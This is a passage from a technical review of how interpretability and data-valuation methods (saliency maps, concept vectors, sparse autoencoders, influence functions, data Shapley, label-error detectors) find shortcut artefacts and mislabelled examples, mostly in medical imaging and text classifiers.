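| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution can find a visible artefact if someone already suspects it and looks at images that contain it, but they also warn of false alarms. The table supports the warning more clearly than the conclusion. With the gradient method, the defective model's maps matched the tag with a score of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for a model that ignores the tag. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the defective model's (0.76 against 0.71).

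The index may be part of the problem, because it gives a score of $c_1c_2/c_1c_2 = 1$ to any window where the mask and the map are both blank. A mask of a small tag is blank nearly everywhere, and a map of a hand X-ray may be blank over the dark film around the hand. If half of the windows are blank in both, those windows alone contribute about 0.5 to the score, whatever the map shows at the tag. So the high false-alarm figures may exaggerate how often the maps highlight an unused tag, and the known-signal figures may exaggerate how well the methods find a used one.

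Guided backpropagation scored highest on all four measures, but on three of them a high score is bad. This method follows the gradient backwards through the network and discards negative values. In their earlier study, Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change when someone resets the weights in a network's upper layers. Maps that depend so little on what the model has learned will look alike for a defective and a normal model.

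All four methods failed on the blurred background. On hand X-rays, the known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, and guided backpropagation, the best method for the tag, was the worst. The signal in a blurred image is a lack of detail over a large area, so there is no object for a map to outline. Differences in image sharpness between hospitals are a real example of this artefact. The size of the failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix, apparently for the same comparison on hand X-rays, has scores from 0.49 to 0.92.

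### Concept activation vectors

A saliency map shows where the relevance lies, and someone still has to work out what is there. A concept activation vector instead represents a named concept, such as "hospital tag", as a direction inside the network. To test a concept with the TCAV method, an investigator follows four steps:

1. Collect images that contain the concept and others that do not.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations of one layer.
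3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept vector $v$.
4. For each image of the class in question, compute how fast the class score changes when the activations move in the direction of $v$.

The last step is a dot product, $\nabla h_k \cdot v$, where $\nabla h_k$ is the gradient of the score for class $k$ with respect to the layer's activations. Suppose the layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) for tagged images and (1, 1) for the others. The tag's direction $v$ is then (1, 0). If the score for "pre-puberty" rises by 0.8 per unit of the first neuron and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second, its sensitivity to the tag is 0.8. The usual summary is the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity.

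In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept and trained the linear classifier 100 times to reduce the risk that a direction would look important by chance. Besides the artefacts, they tested six parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge bone age. When they tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method separated defective models from normal ones, with fewer false alarms than attribution. It failed to separate them for the blur, even when they tested the blur as a concept.

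They then simulated an investigator who does not suspect the artefact and tests only concepts for the six parts of the hand. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between defective and normal models. This does not prove that the scores are the same, but they gave no obvious warning of the artefact. The method is also of limited use to someone who does suspect a tag. That person could paste the tag onto clean images and see whether the predictions change, which is more direct and does not require hundreds of tagged examples.

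When the training images were ranked by their influence on a prediction, more of the top-ranked images contained the artefact for the defective model than for the normal one, but again only if the investigator started from a test image that contained it. The defective model also scored better than the normal one on another common check, whether the most influential images belong to the right class.

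### Whether maps of clean images contain a warning

The title of the 2022 paper claims that explanations may be ineffective for unknown artefacts. For attribution methods, the evidence for this comes mainly from the cause-for-concern measure, which in the tag experiment on hand X-rays compares the two models' maps of untagged images. But three of the four methods scored only between 0.35 and 0.39, and the researchers define 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The two models' maps of untagged images were therefore rather different, which could mean that they contained signs of a problem that nobody knew how to interpret.

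A similarity of 0.37 between the maps of a defective and a normal model could also be due to chance variation in training, because two normal models may produce different maps as well. Comparing normal models with each other would test this. The score is a sign of the defect if the normal models' maps are clearly more similar to each other, with a score of 0.7 for example, but not if they also score 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have made this comparison, but they do not report it.

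Other studies suggest that normal models can differ a lot. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks of the same design trained to detect glaucoma on different parts of one dataset. For two of the four designs, the median correlation between their maps was generally between 0 and 0.25. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied substantially in how much their maps overlapped regions that experts had marked. These studies used measures other than SSIM, so their figures cannot directly serve as the missing baseline.

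SSIM can also be high for maps that have little in common. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues drew gradient maps of small pictures of clothing, using one network trained to classify clothing and another trained to read handwritten digits. The SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.70, but the rank correlation between the pixels' scores was 0.001.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether explanations of defective and normal models differ by more than chance. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They then trained another classifier to judge from a single explanation whether it came from a defective model. They trained this classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using new images. Its accuracy is the explainer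 divergence score. If defective and normal models produce the same range of explanations, the score is 50%. A higher score means that the explanations differ by more than the chance variation among normal models.

The images were simple drawings of shapes, either flat or three-dimensional. The planted artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and faint noise over the whole image. The most relevant scores are those for clean images from classes that never had the artefact:

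| Images and artefact | Integrated gradients | Influential training examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 59.0% | 86.0% | 57.8% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 68.9% | 82.9% | 59.6% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 61.0% | 70.7% | 65.2% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.7% | 84.4% | 63.6% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.4% | 64.5% | 56.6% |

All of the scores are above 50%. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier recognised defective models almost perfectly from heat maps in which the researchers could see nothing unusual. So in this setting the maps contained information about the defects that people could not see.

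Cardozo and colleagues also showed how uninformative the earlier measures can be. Their heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for ideal maps, while the explainer divergence score for the noise maps was 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images have an SSIM below 0.001. The two teams presumably scaled their images differently, so SSIM scores from different studies can't be safely compared.

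The high scores do not show that the classifiers could detect unknown artefacts. Each classifier was trained on maps from 70 models with the artefact it had to detect, which an investigator with one suspicious model would not have. A harder test would be to train a classifier on stripes and test it on squares. The classifiers may also have detected a general effect of the planted artefact. For example, integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and for the baseline, so if defective models were more or less confident than normal ones, a classifier could use the maps to tell them apart. That difference would be real, but it would not tell an investigator what to look for in the data.

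### Automated searches for shortcuts in images

These experiments used small or older convolutional networks, and an investigator had to choose which images or concepts to examine. The 2022 study included a small trial of an automatic alternative, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. This method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

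Most of the newer tools search inside the network instead, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature or unit, and many correspond to something recognisable. People find out what a unit represents by looking at the images that activate it most. *BlueGlass (2025)* describes a unit for hands in a model that locates objects in photographs. The model sometimes reported a knife or a phone where there was only a hand. Nobody had to propose "hand" as a concept in advance, but a person still had to look at the images and notice the problem.

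Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to look for misleading cues. They planted the defect by choosing which X-rays to include, without editing any. Their training set contained 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the disease perfectly. A sparse autoencoder produced 12,288 units, and the researchers kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. The language model then described each of these units and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a misleading cue.

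The language model gave 24 units a score of 8 or more when instructed to look for tubes and drains, and 38 when given broader instructions. The 38 included units for drains, ECG leads, printed text and the edges of the image. The broader instructions still mentioned medical equipment, so the drain was not a completely unknown artefact.

Fel and colleagues had labels for the drains, so they could check the answer. They used the highly rated units to sort 600 other X-rays by how strongly the suspicious cues appeared, and from the sorted X-rays they computed eight directions in the network's 768-dimensional representation. They then used the labels to compute the direction that separates X-rays with drains from those without. This direction lay almost entirely within the space spanned by the eight directions (0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap). Eight random directions would give about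 0.10.

They then retrained the final layer with a penalty for relying on these directions. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. With the penalty, it was at least as high as with balanced data. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so the standard error at 56% is about 10 points for a single model. The researchers had also used the drain labels to include equal numbers of each combination in the 600 X-rays, and a hospital that had never considered drains would not have such a set.

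Sparse autoencoders can also mix up features that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong (2025)* found that when one feature was positively correlated with others, the units for those other features also contained part of it. This was in small artificial models where the true features were known. A shortcut is always correlated with the class in the training data, so a unit for drains might also contain some real signs of a collapsed lung. Penalising that unit could then remove useful evidence.

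*"World Knowledge" in the Weights (2026)* tries to avoid relying on human or machine judges. It traces how concepts inside a vision model feed into one another, and flags a concept if the model relies on it for a class although the two rarely occur together in unbiased images. The procedure found such concepts for freight cars and hummingbirds in a model trained on ImageNet. The requirement for unbiased images is hard to meet. If every available X-ray of a sick patient has a tag, the tag and the disease occur together, and the rule will not flag the tag.

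Another approach automates the intervention test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent (2025)* describes a program that proposes a visual attribute a model may rely on, runs experiments on the model, and revises the proposal when the results do not fit. This is closer to a diagnosis than a heat map is, because the program tests every proposal. The findings still concern what the model uses, so someone has to decide whether the attribute is a flaw in the data.

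Some shortcuts can be found without any explanation method. Garg and colleagues use a procedure that repeatedly separates the examples a model gets wrong. They tested it on a well-known set of images of birds pasted onto land and water. Without any information about the backgrounds, it put 82% of the landbirds on water into its "hard" groups. They also describe a rival method, ExMap, which clusters heat maps to find such groups. Separating errors works only if the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. The chest-drain experiment had no exceptions, so a model could follow the shortcut without making any training errors.

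### Planted sentences and word patterns in text

An artefact of known size is easy to plant in text. He and colleagues added the sentence "I have watched this movie last year" to the end of a tenth of a set of film reviews and trained the model to give all of these the same answer. In one of their three tests, they saved copies of the model during training and measured how likely each copy was to give the planted answer and how much of the planted sentence was among the words that the attribution method scored highest. If the method is faithful, the two measurements should rise together.

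On the film reviews, integrated gradients had the highest average correlation over the three tests, 0.82. The variant that had done much better on planes and cats scored 0.49. How well a method works on one kind of artefact is evidently a poor predictor of how well it works on another.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched for shortcuts that were already in the data. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had found that models often guess "contradiction" when they see a negation, and "follows" when the sentences share many words, so there was a partly known answer to check against. The procedure works as follows:

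1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and repeat the check on data set aside for this purpose.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the usual label would be wrong, to see whether the classifier predicts that label anyway.
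4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the predicted probability moves.

Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The rewriting test confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them, and that the later RoBERTa used six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it. Someone who only counted words would have wrongly reported it as a shortcut.

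Ravuru and Srivastava also included a control with no shortcuts to find. In film reviews, words of praise occur with positive labels because they express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect. Thirteen such patterns were common enough to test, and the procedure correctly confirmed none of them as a shortcut. This is valuable evidence because the attribution methods in the 2022 study had trouble with this kind of false alarm.

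They then tried several ways to repair the models. The best gave less weight to training examples that the confirmed patterns alone could classify. It raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, while accuracy on ordinary test data fell by no more than 1.2 points. The gain varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of over 4 points.

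When a text contained several patterns, the language model in the rewriting test usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. A rewrite may also change more than intended, although 94 of the 100 that the researchers checked had kept their correct label. The search is limited to patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a writer's style, for instance.

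## Experiments with mislabelled training examples

A saliency map can highlight a hospital tag because the tag is part of the image, but a wrong label appears nowhere in the image. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images for their bird and dog classifier to test whether attribution could still reveal wrong labels. Accuracy on test images fell from 94% to 88%.

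They then compared two saliency maps of the same mislabelled image, one from the model trained on the wrong label and one from a model trained on the right label. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every attribution method they tried. They concluded that these methods may be ineffective for finding wrong labels.

A saliency map shows where the evidence lies, while a label error concerns what the evidence was supposed to mean. A model that has learned to call a certain bird a dog may still look at the beak and wings. In a two-class model whose probabilities add up to 1, this is a matter of arithmetic. If $p$ is the probability of "dog", then the gradient for "bird" is

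$$\frac{\partial(1-p)}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}$$

The study's gradient maps use absolute values, so the maps of the evidence for "bird" and for "dog" are identical.

A similarity of 0.73 might still be unusually low if two models trained on correct labels typically score 0.95. But someone looking for label errors could not make this comparison, because it requires a model trained on the correct label.

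Loss attribution does depend on the label, but a high loss is a warning sign by itself, without dividing it among pixels.

### Influence functions

Training-data attribution scores training examples instead of pixels. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's loss would change if one example had not been in the training set. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so they estimate the change with a formula from statistics:

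$$\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training example with its label, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the example whose loss is of interest, and $\hat\theta$ are the fitted parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is how the loss on an example changes with each parameter. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values.

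The result is the rate at which the loss on $z_{\text{test}}$ changes as $z$ gets more weight in training. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the loss changes by about $-\mathcal I/n$. Some researchers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example.

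Koh and Liang look for wrong labels by computing each training example's influence on its own loss, or self-influence. A wrong label contradicts the labels of similar examples, so the model fits it mainly because that example is in the training set.

Suppose 100 spam emails all contain the word "lottery", and somebody has mislabelled 10 of them as ordinary. A logistic regression with a single weight for this word gives each email a 90% probability of being spam. The gradient of the loss is −0.1 for a correctly labelled email and 0.9 for a mislabelled one, and $H$ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

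| Label | Self-influence | Estimated rise in the email's loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.1² / 0.09 = −0.11 | 0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.9² / 0.09 = −9 | 0.09 |

The mislabelled examples have 81 times as much self-influence as the correctly labelled ones. Retraining without one of the mislabelled examples would raise the loss on that example by 0.095, which is close to the self-influence estimate.

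Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the influence estimate is less accurate when several examples are removed at once. Adding up the estimated effects of removing all ten wrong labels gives a spam probability of 96%, but only spam labels would remain, so the actual probability would approach 100%. Basu and colleagues add a second-order term for such groups, which brings the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

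Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 training emails, using logistic regression on the words in each email. They flipped 10% of the labels and simulated a reviewer who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong label. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, the reviewer needed fewer checks to repair the dataset in this order than in random order or in order of training loss.

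The formula assumes that training has found the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimated and actual effects of removing the 100 most influential examples still had a correlation of 0.86.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried self-influence on their flipped bird and dog labels. For 50 examples, they had to check 11% of the training set on average. If this is the average position of a wrong label in the ranking, random order would give 50%. A perfect ranking would give 5%, because the wrong labels would fill the first tenth. They call the result promising but say it needs much more testing.

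### Data Shapley values

The effect of removing one example can be zero even if its label is wrong, because the remaining examples may outvote it anyway. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, therefore average an example's effect over training sets of every size, using the Shapley rule:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb E_\pi\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

$\pi$ is a random order of the training examples, $S_\pi^i$ is the set of examples before $i$ in that order, and $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only on $S$.

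Consider three similar spam emails, $a$ and $b$ with the right label and $c$ with the wrong one. The classifier copies the majority label and guesses if there is a tie or no data. Its accuracy on further emails of this kind is:

| Training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Empty | 50% |
| $a$ or $b$ alone | 100% |
| $c$ alone | 0% |
| $c$ with one of the others | 50% |
| $a$ and $b$ | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

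Adding $c$ first or second lowers accuracy by 50 points, while adding it last changes nothing, so its value is −33 points. The other two are worth about 42 points each. Removing $c$ from the full set does not change the accuracy, so leave-one-out would give it a value of zero.

These values take a lot of computation because every step requires training a model. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the training examples and stop each pass when performance is close to that of a model trained on all the data. They count the remaining effects in that pass as zero.

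Ghorbani and Zou tested their method on three datasets with planted label errors: 3,000 emails with 600 wrong labels, 1,000 pictures of flowers with 100 wrong labels, and 1,000 pictures of clothing with 100 wrong labels. Checking the examples from lowest value to highest found the errors early in all three. The leave-one-out method worked reasonably well for the flowers but was little better than random order for the emails and clothing. They did not compare their method with ranking by loss, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

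The method also needs reliable labels for the examples used to measure performance. If those labels contain the same systematic error as the training labels, the wrong training labels will appear valuable. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* reports a related problem with models that detect hardened plaque on dental X-rays. The full harm done by wrong training labels was visible only when the models were tested on accurately labelled data.

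According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), data Shapley is increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. However, a low value can have many causes. Ghorbani and Zou applied data Shapley to 1,155 pictures of skin lesions they had collected by searching for each lesion's name online. Removing the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised accuracy on expert-labelled images from 29.6% to 37.8%. They expected the collection to contain wrong labels, irrelevant pictures and poor-quality images, but the improvement does not show how much each mattered. In *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection*, Bloch and Friedrich (2021) used data Shapley to look for the most informative subjects in Alzheimer's datasets, where patients also differ because of the disease, the scanning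 protocol and errors in processing the scans.

### Tracing errors through a data pipeline

The faulty record may be in the source data used to create the training examples. For example, if a hospital's software labels patients by joining their records to a table of diagnosis codes, one wrong row in the table could mislabel hundreds of patients. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) extend data Shapley values to such source records in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*.

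Their program, DataScope, tracks which source rows each training example depends on. If an example comes from joining patient row $a_1$ to code row $b_3$, it gets the formula $a_1 \cdot b_3$, because it disappears if either row is removed. An example that could come from either of two rows gets a sum instead. The value of a source row is its average effect on performance, including its effect through every training example that depends on it.

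Karlaš and colleagues avoid training thousands of models by replacing the real classifier with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Adding an example affects the vote only if it is among the nearest, so for many kinds of pipeline DataScope can count the relevant subsets without listing them all. They report that DataScope is up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on random sampling and about as good or better at finding data problems. However, its values measure how much each source row matters to the nearest-neighbour classifier, and a row could matter more or less to the real one.

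### Methods that use only predictions and labels

Many methods for finding label errors are not explanation methods. The simplest ranks training examples by loss, starting with those whose recorded label the model gives the lowest probability. This works poorly when a neural network has memorised its training data, because even wrong labels then have a low loss.

Confident learning avoids this by using a model's predictions on examples that were not in its training data. If the model gives the recorded label a low probability, the method treats the label as suspect. It also estimates how common each kind of mislabelling is.

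Another method, area under the margin (AUM), watches the network while it learns. For an example with recorded label $y$, it averages

$$s_y(t) - \max_{k \ne y} s_k(t)$$

over the course of training, where $s_k(t)$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ at time $t$. Other birds teach the network that a mislabelled bird is a bird, while its own label pulls the other way. Even if the network memorises the wrong label in the end, the average margin stays low.

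SimiFeat doesn't need a trained classifier. It assumes that similar examples should usually have the same label, and compares each example's label with those of the most similar examples.

CINCER finds suspicious examples with much the same rule as AUM, then, as an explanation, shows an expert a training example that supports the suspicion. For a suspicious "no pneumonia" label, this might be a similar X-ray labelled "pneumonia", and the expert could then decide which of the two labels is wrong. The explanation may help the expert correct the label, but CINCER doesn't use it to find suspicious examples.

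### The AQuA benchmark

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared these last four methods on images, text, tables and time series, with four kinds of label error planted at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. SimiFeat ranked first overall, closely followed by CINCER, and confident learning ranked last.

Their main measure is a weighted F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100. It calculates F1 separately for wrong and correct labels and weights the two by how common they are. Since most labels are correct, even a method that never flags anything gets a high score. If the share of wrong labels is $r$, its score as a fraction of 1 is

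$$\frac{2(1-r)^2}{2-r}$$

which gives 97.0, 85.3 and 45.0 at the three error rates, or 75.8 on average. The table compares this with some of the published results for errors spread evenly over the classes:

| Dataset | AUM | CINCER | Confident learning | SimiFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 75.2 | 74.4 | 43.2 | 74.5 |
| Clothing pictures | 75.0 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Film reviews | 75.6 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 78.5 |
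| Varieties of dry bean | 75.7 | 91.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 75.6 | 88.4 | 49.7 | 83.3 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 75.5 | 79.0 | 53.7 | 78.4 |
| Flagging nothing | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 |

AUM scored between 75.0 and 76.0 on 15 of the 16 datasets, which suggests that it flagged almost nothing with the benchmark's settings. On the chest X-rays, no method did better than flagging nothing.

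Confident learning must have flagged many correct labels to score so low. One likely reason is that some of the classifiers were weak, since a classifier that is often wrong will disagree with many correct labels. Confident learning did worst on a dataset of crop types, where it scored 16.3 and the classifiers had a weighted F1 of only 39.1 before the researchers planted any errors. Weak classifiers cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifiers for dry beans were good. Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, because someone with a real dataset does not know where the errors are and cannot tune a method to find them.

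Weighted F1 is also a poor guide for a hospital that can pay a doctor to recheck only 200 labels. Suppose 300 of its 10,000 labels are wrong, and a method puts 120 of them among its 200 most suspicious. Then 60% of the labels the doctor checks would be wrong, compared with 3% if they were chosen at random, and the doctor would find 40% of all the errors. Yet the weighted F1 would be 97.1, barely above the 95.5 for flagging nothing. Koh and Liang's simulation is closer to what the hospital needs because it measures how many errors a reviewer finds after a given number of checks.

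Another drawback of planting errors is that the original labels already contain mistakes. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. In an experiment with 2% planted errors, the original mistakes could outnumber the planted ones, and each original mistake that a method finds would count as a false alarm. Having experts check the flagged examples avoids this problem, but they normally see only those examples, so they can't count the errors that the method missed.

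Finding errors also did not reliably improve the classifiers. Goswami and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained new classifiers, but overall, cleaning with AUM, CINCER or SimiFeat did not differ significantly from no cleaning. On the chest X-rays, evenly spread errors lowered the classifiers' weighted F1 from 56.0 to 49.6. Cleaning with CINCER raised it to 52.2, while confident learning lowered it to 19.1. Errors concentrated in one group may harm that group more than evenly spread errors do.

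### Suspected errors in Alzheimer's diagnoses

Feature attribution may be more useful for label errors when the same person has several labels over time. *Detecting label noise in longitudinal Alzheimer's data with explainable artificial intelligence* (Sorino, Lombardi and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP to look for inconsistent diagnoses in patients with repeated visits. In an earlier study with a similar design, *A robust framework to investigate the reliability and stability*, the model uses clinical measures and neuropsychological test results to classify a person at each visit as normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease.

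Sorino and colleagues train their model on everyone except one person, then apply it to that person's visits. As with confident learning, this prevents the model from memorising the diagnoses it is used to check. They compute SHAP values for each visit and track how the values change across visits. They use data from people whose cognitive state is stable to set thresholds for how much change is normal.

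Suppose a patient's diagnosis changes from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease between two visits. If the SHAP values have changed far more than they do in stable people, the patient's condition has probably changed. If they have barely changed, the test results give little support for the new diagnosis, and one of the two diagnoses may be wrong.

A simpler method would compare the change in predicted probability with the change in diagnosis. SHAP also shows which test results changed, and it can reveal changes that cancel out in the prediction. Comparing the two methods on diagnoses known to be wrong would show whether the extra information helps to find errors.

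The study leaves all the recorded diagnoses unchanged and only suggests which ones doctors may want to reassess. Doctors could test these suggestions by reassessing a mixture of flagged and unflagged patients without knowing which diagnoses the program flagged. If the flagged diagnoses were wrong much more often than the unflagged ones, the method would be useful. Agreement with the model's own predictions would not be enough, because the model learned from other patients' diagnoses and may have learned the same mistakes.

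Later visits also don't reliably show whether an earlier diagnosis was wrong. According to *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, about 15% of people with mild cognitive impairment develop Alzheimer's disease each year, but some return to normal. When a person's diagnosis improves, both diagnoses may therefore be correct. *A multilayer multimodal detection and prediction model based on explainable artificial intelligence* excluded everyone whose diagnosis had improved, because of possible misdiagnosis. If some of those people had really recovered, the exclusion removed correct labels along with the wrong ones.

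### Hard examples with correct labels

Most of these methods can flag an unusual example as an error even when its label is correct. For example, the training set might contain four emails with the word "seminar" as well as the 100 about lotteries. Three of the four are spam and one is a genuine invitation, all correctly labelled. The model has a separate weight for each word, and no email contains both "seminar" and "lottery".

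| Email | Loss | Estimated rise in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, wrong label | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Lottery, right label | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Seminar, genuine invitation | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Seminar, spam | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Ranking by loss puts the ten mislabelled emails first and the genuine invitation just behind them. Ranking by self-influence puts the genuine invitation far ahead of all the other emails, because so few of them contain its word. It also ranks the three correctly labelled seminar spams almost as high as the mislabelled emails.

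Ambiguous examples cause the same difficulty. In the dog and fish photographs that Koh and Liang used, the model was least confident about a training image that contained both a dog and a fish. Such images have a high loss and therefore a lot of influence. Neither label is exactly wrong, so a reviewer could only remove the image or give it both labels.

Koh and Liang also created a performance problem without changing any labels. They started with the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these predictions, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.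 Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child.

The influence scores correctly identified the examples that caused the errors, but those examples were labelled correctly. Someone who took high influence as a sign of mislabelling might have deleted the only examples of children in the data, when the right fix was to restore the missing ones.

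Correctly labelled examples can also have low Data Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou valued face pictures for training a model to recognise gender, and measured performance on a set balanced by sex and skin colour. Only 21% of the people in the training pictures were women, and every picture with a negative value showed a man. These pictures may have had low values because there were already so many like them, rather than because they were mislabelled. Using the values to select and reweight the training pictures raised accuracy on the balanced set from 84.1% to 91.5%.

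Ghorbani and Zou also valued the contributions of 22 British health centres to a model that predicts colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. They suspect that its patients were unusual. In the data as a whole, older people were more likely to get the disease, but in Nottingham there was no significant age difference between those who got it and those who did not. The training data contained 3,180 people, about 145 per centre, so the missing age difference could be due to chance. One could not tell from the value alone whether a centre had unusual patients or careless records.

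New labels from several people can help distinguish mislabelled examples from ambiguous or hard ones. Goswami and colleagues include a set of small photographs, each labelled by 47 to 63 people. If nearly all of them contradict the recorded label, it is probably wrong. If they split evenly, the image is ambiguous. If they agree with the recorded label but the model predicts a different one, the example is hard for the model, and deleting it would make similar cases even harder.

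## Experiments in which one group's labels are wrong

Label errors are sometimes more common in one group than in another. Doctors may miss a disease more often in women than in men, or software that extracts labels from radiology reports may misread the reports in one language. A classifier trained on such labels can perform better on one group than on the other, even if the images are equally clear and the task is equally hard in both. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the classifier can tell the groups apart.

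### How a model learns a separate rule for one group

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain the mechanism with the law of total probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its recorded label and $a$ the patient's group. The first factor is the labelling rule for group $a$, and the second is how clearly the image reveals the group. If an X-ray shows that the patient is a woman, the model can learn the rule for women separately. If the image reveals nothing about the group, $p(a \mid x)$ is each group's share of the data, and the model applies the same average of the rules to everyone.

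Suppose doctors record a quarter of all sick women as healthy, and a certain faint shadow means disease in 60% of patients of either sex. The records then show disease in 45% of the women with this shadow and 60% of the men. A model that predicts disease above 50% will treat patients with the shadow as follows:

| | Probability learned for women | Probability learned for men | Patients the model misses |
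|---|---|---|---|
| Images reveal sex | 45% | 60% | Women |
| Images do not reveal sex, half the patients are women | 52.5% | 52.5% | None |
| Images do not reveal sex, 80% are women | 48% | 48% | Women and men |

In the second row, the men's correct labels prevent the model from failing on women. In the third, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones and the model performs equally badly for both sexes, so no performance gap reveals the problem. Label errors of this size mainly harm borderline cases. A clearer shadow that means disease in 90% of patients would cause no problem in any row, because the records would still show disease in 67.5% of the women with that shadow.

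### Missed diagnoses in X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs

The primer reports experiments from an earlier paper, *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023). The researchers first trained networks to recognise a patient's group from the image alone, using five collections and eleven combinations of collection and group:

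| Images | Group | AUC for recognising the group |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin images | Age | 0.80 |
| Retinal photographs | Age | 0.81 |
| Skin images, another collection | Skin type | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | Age | 0.92 and 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | Race | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

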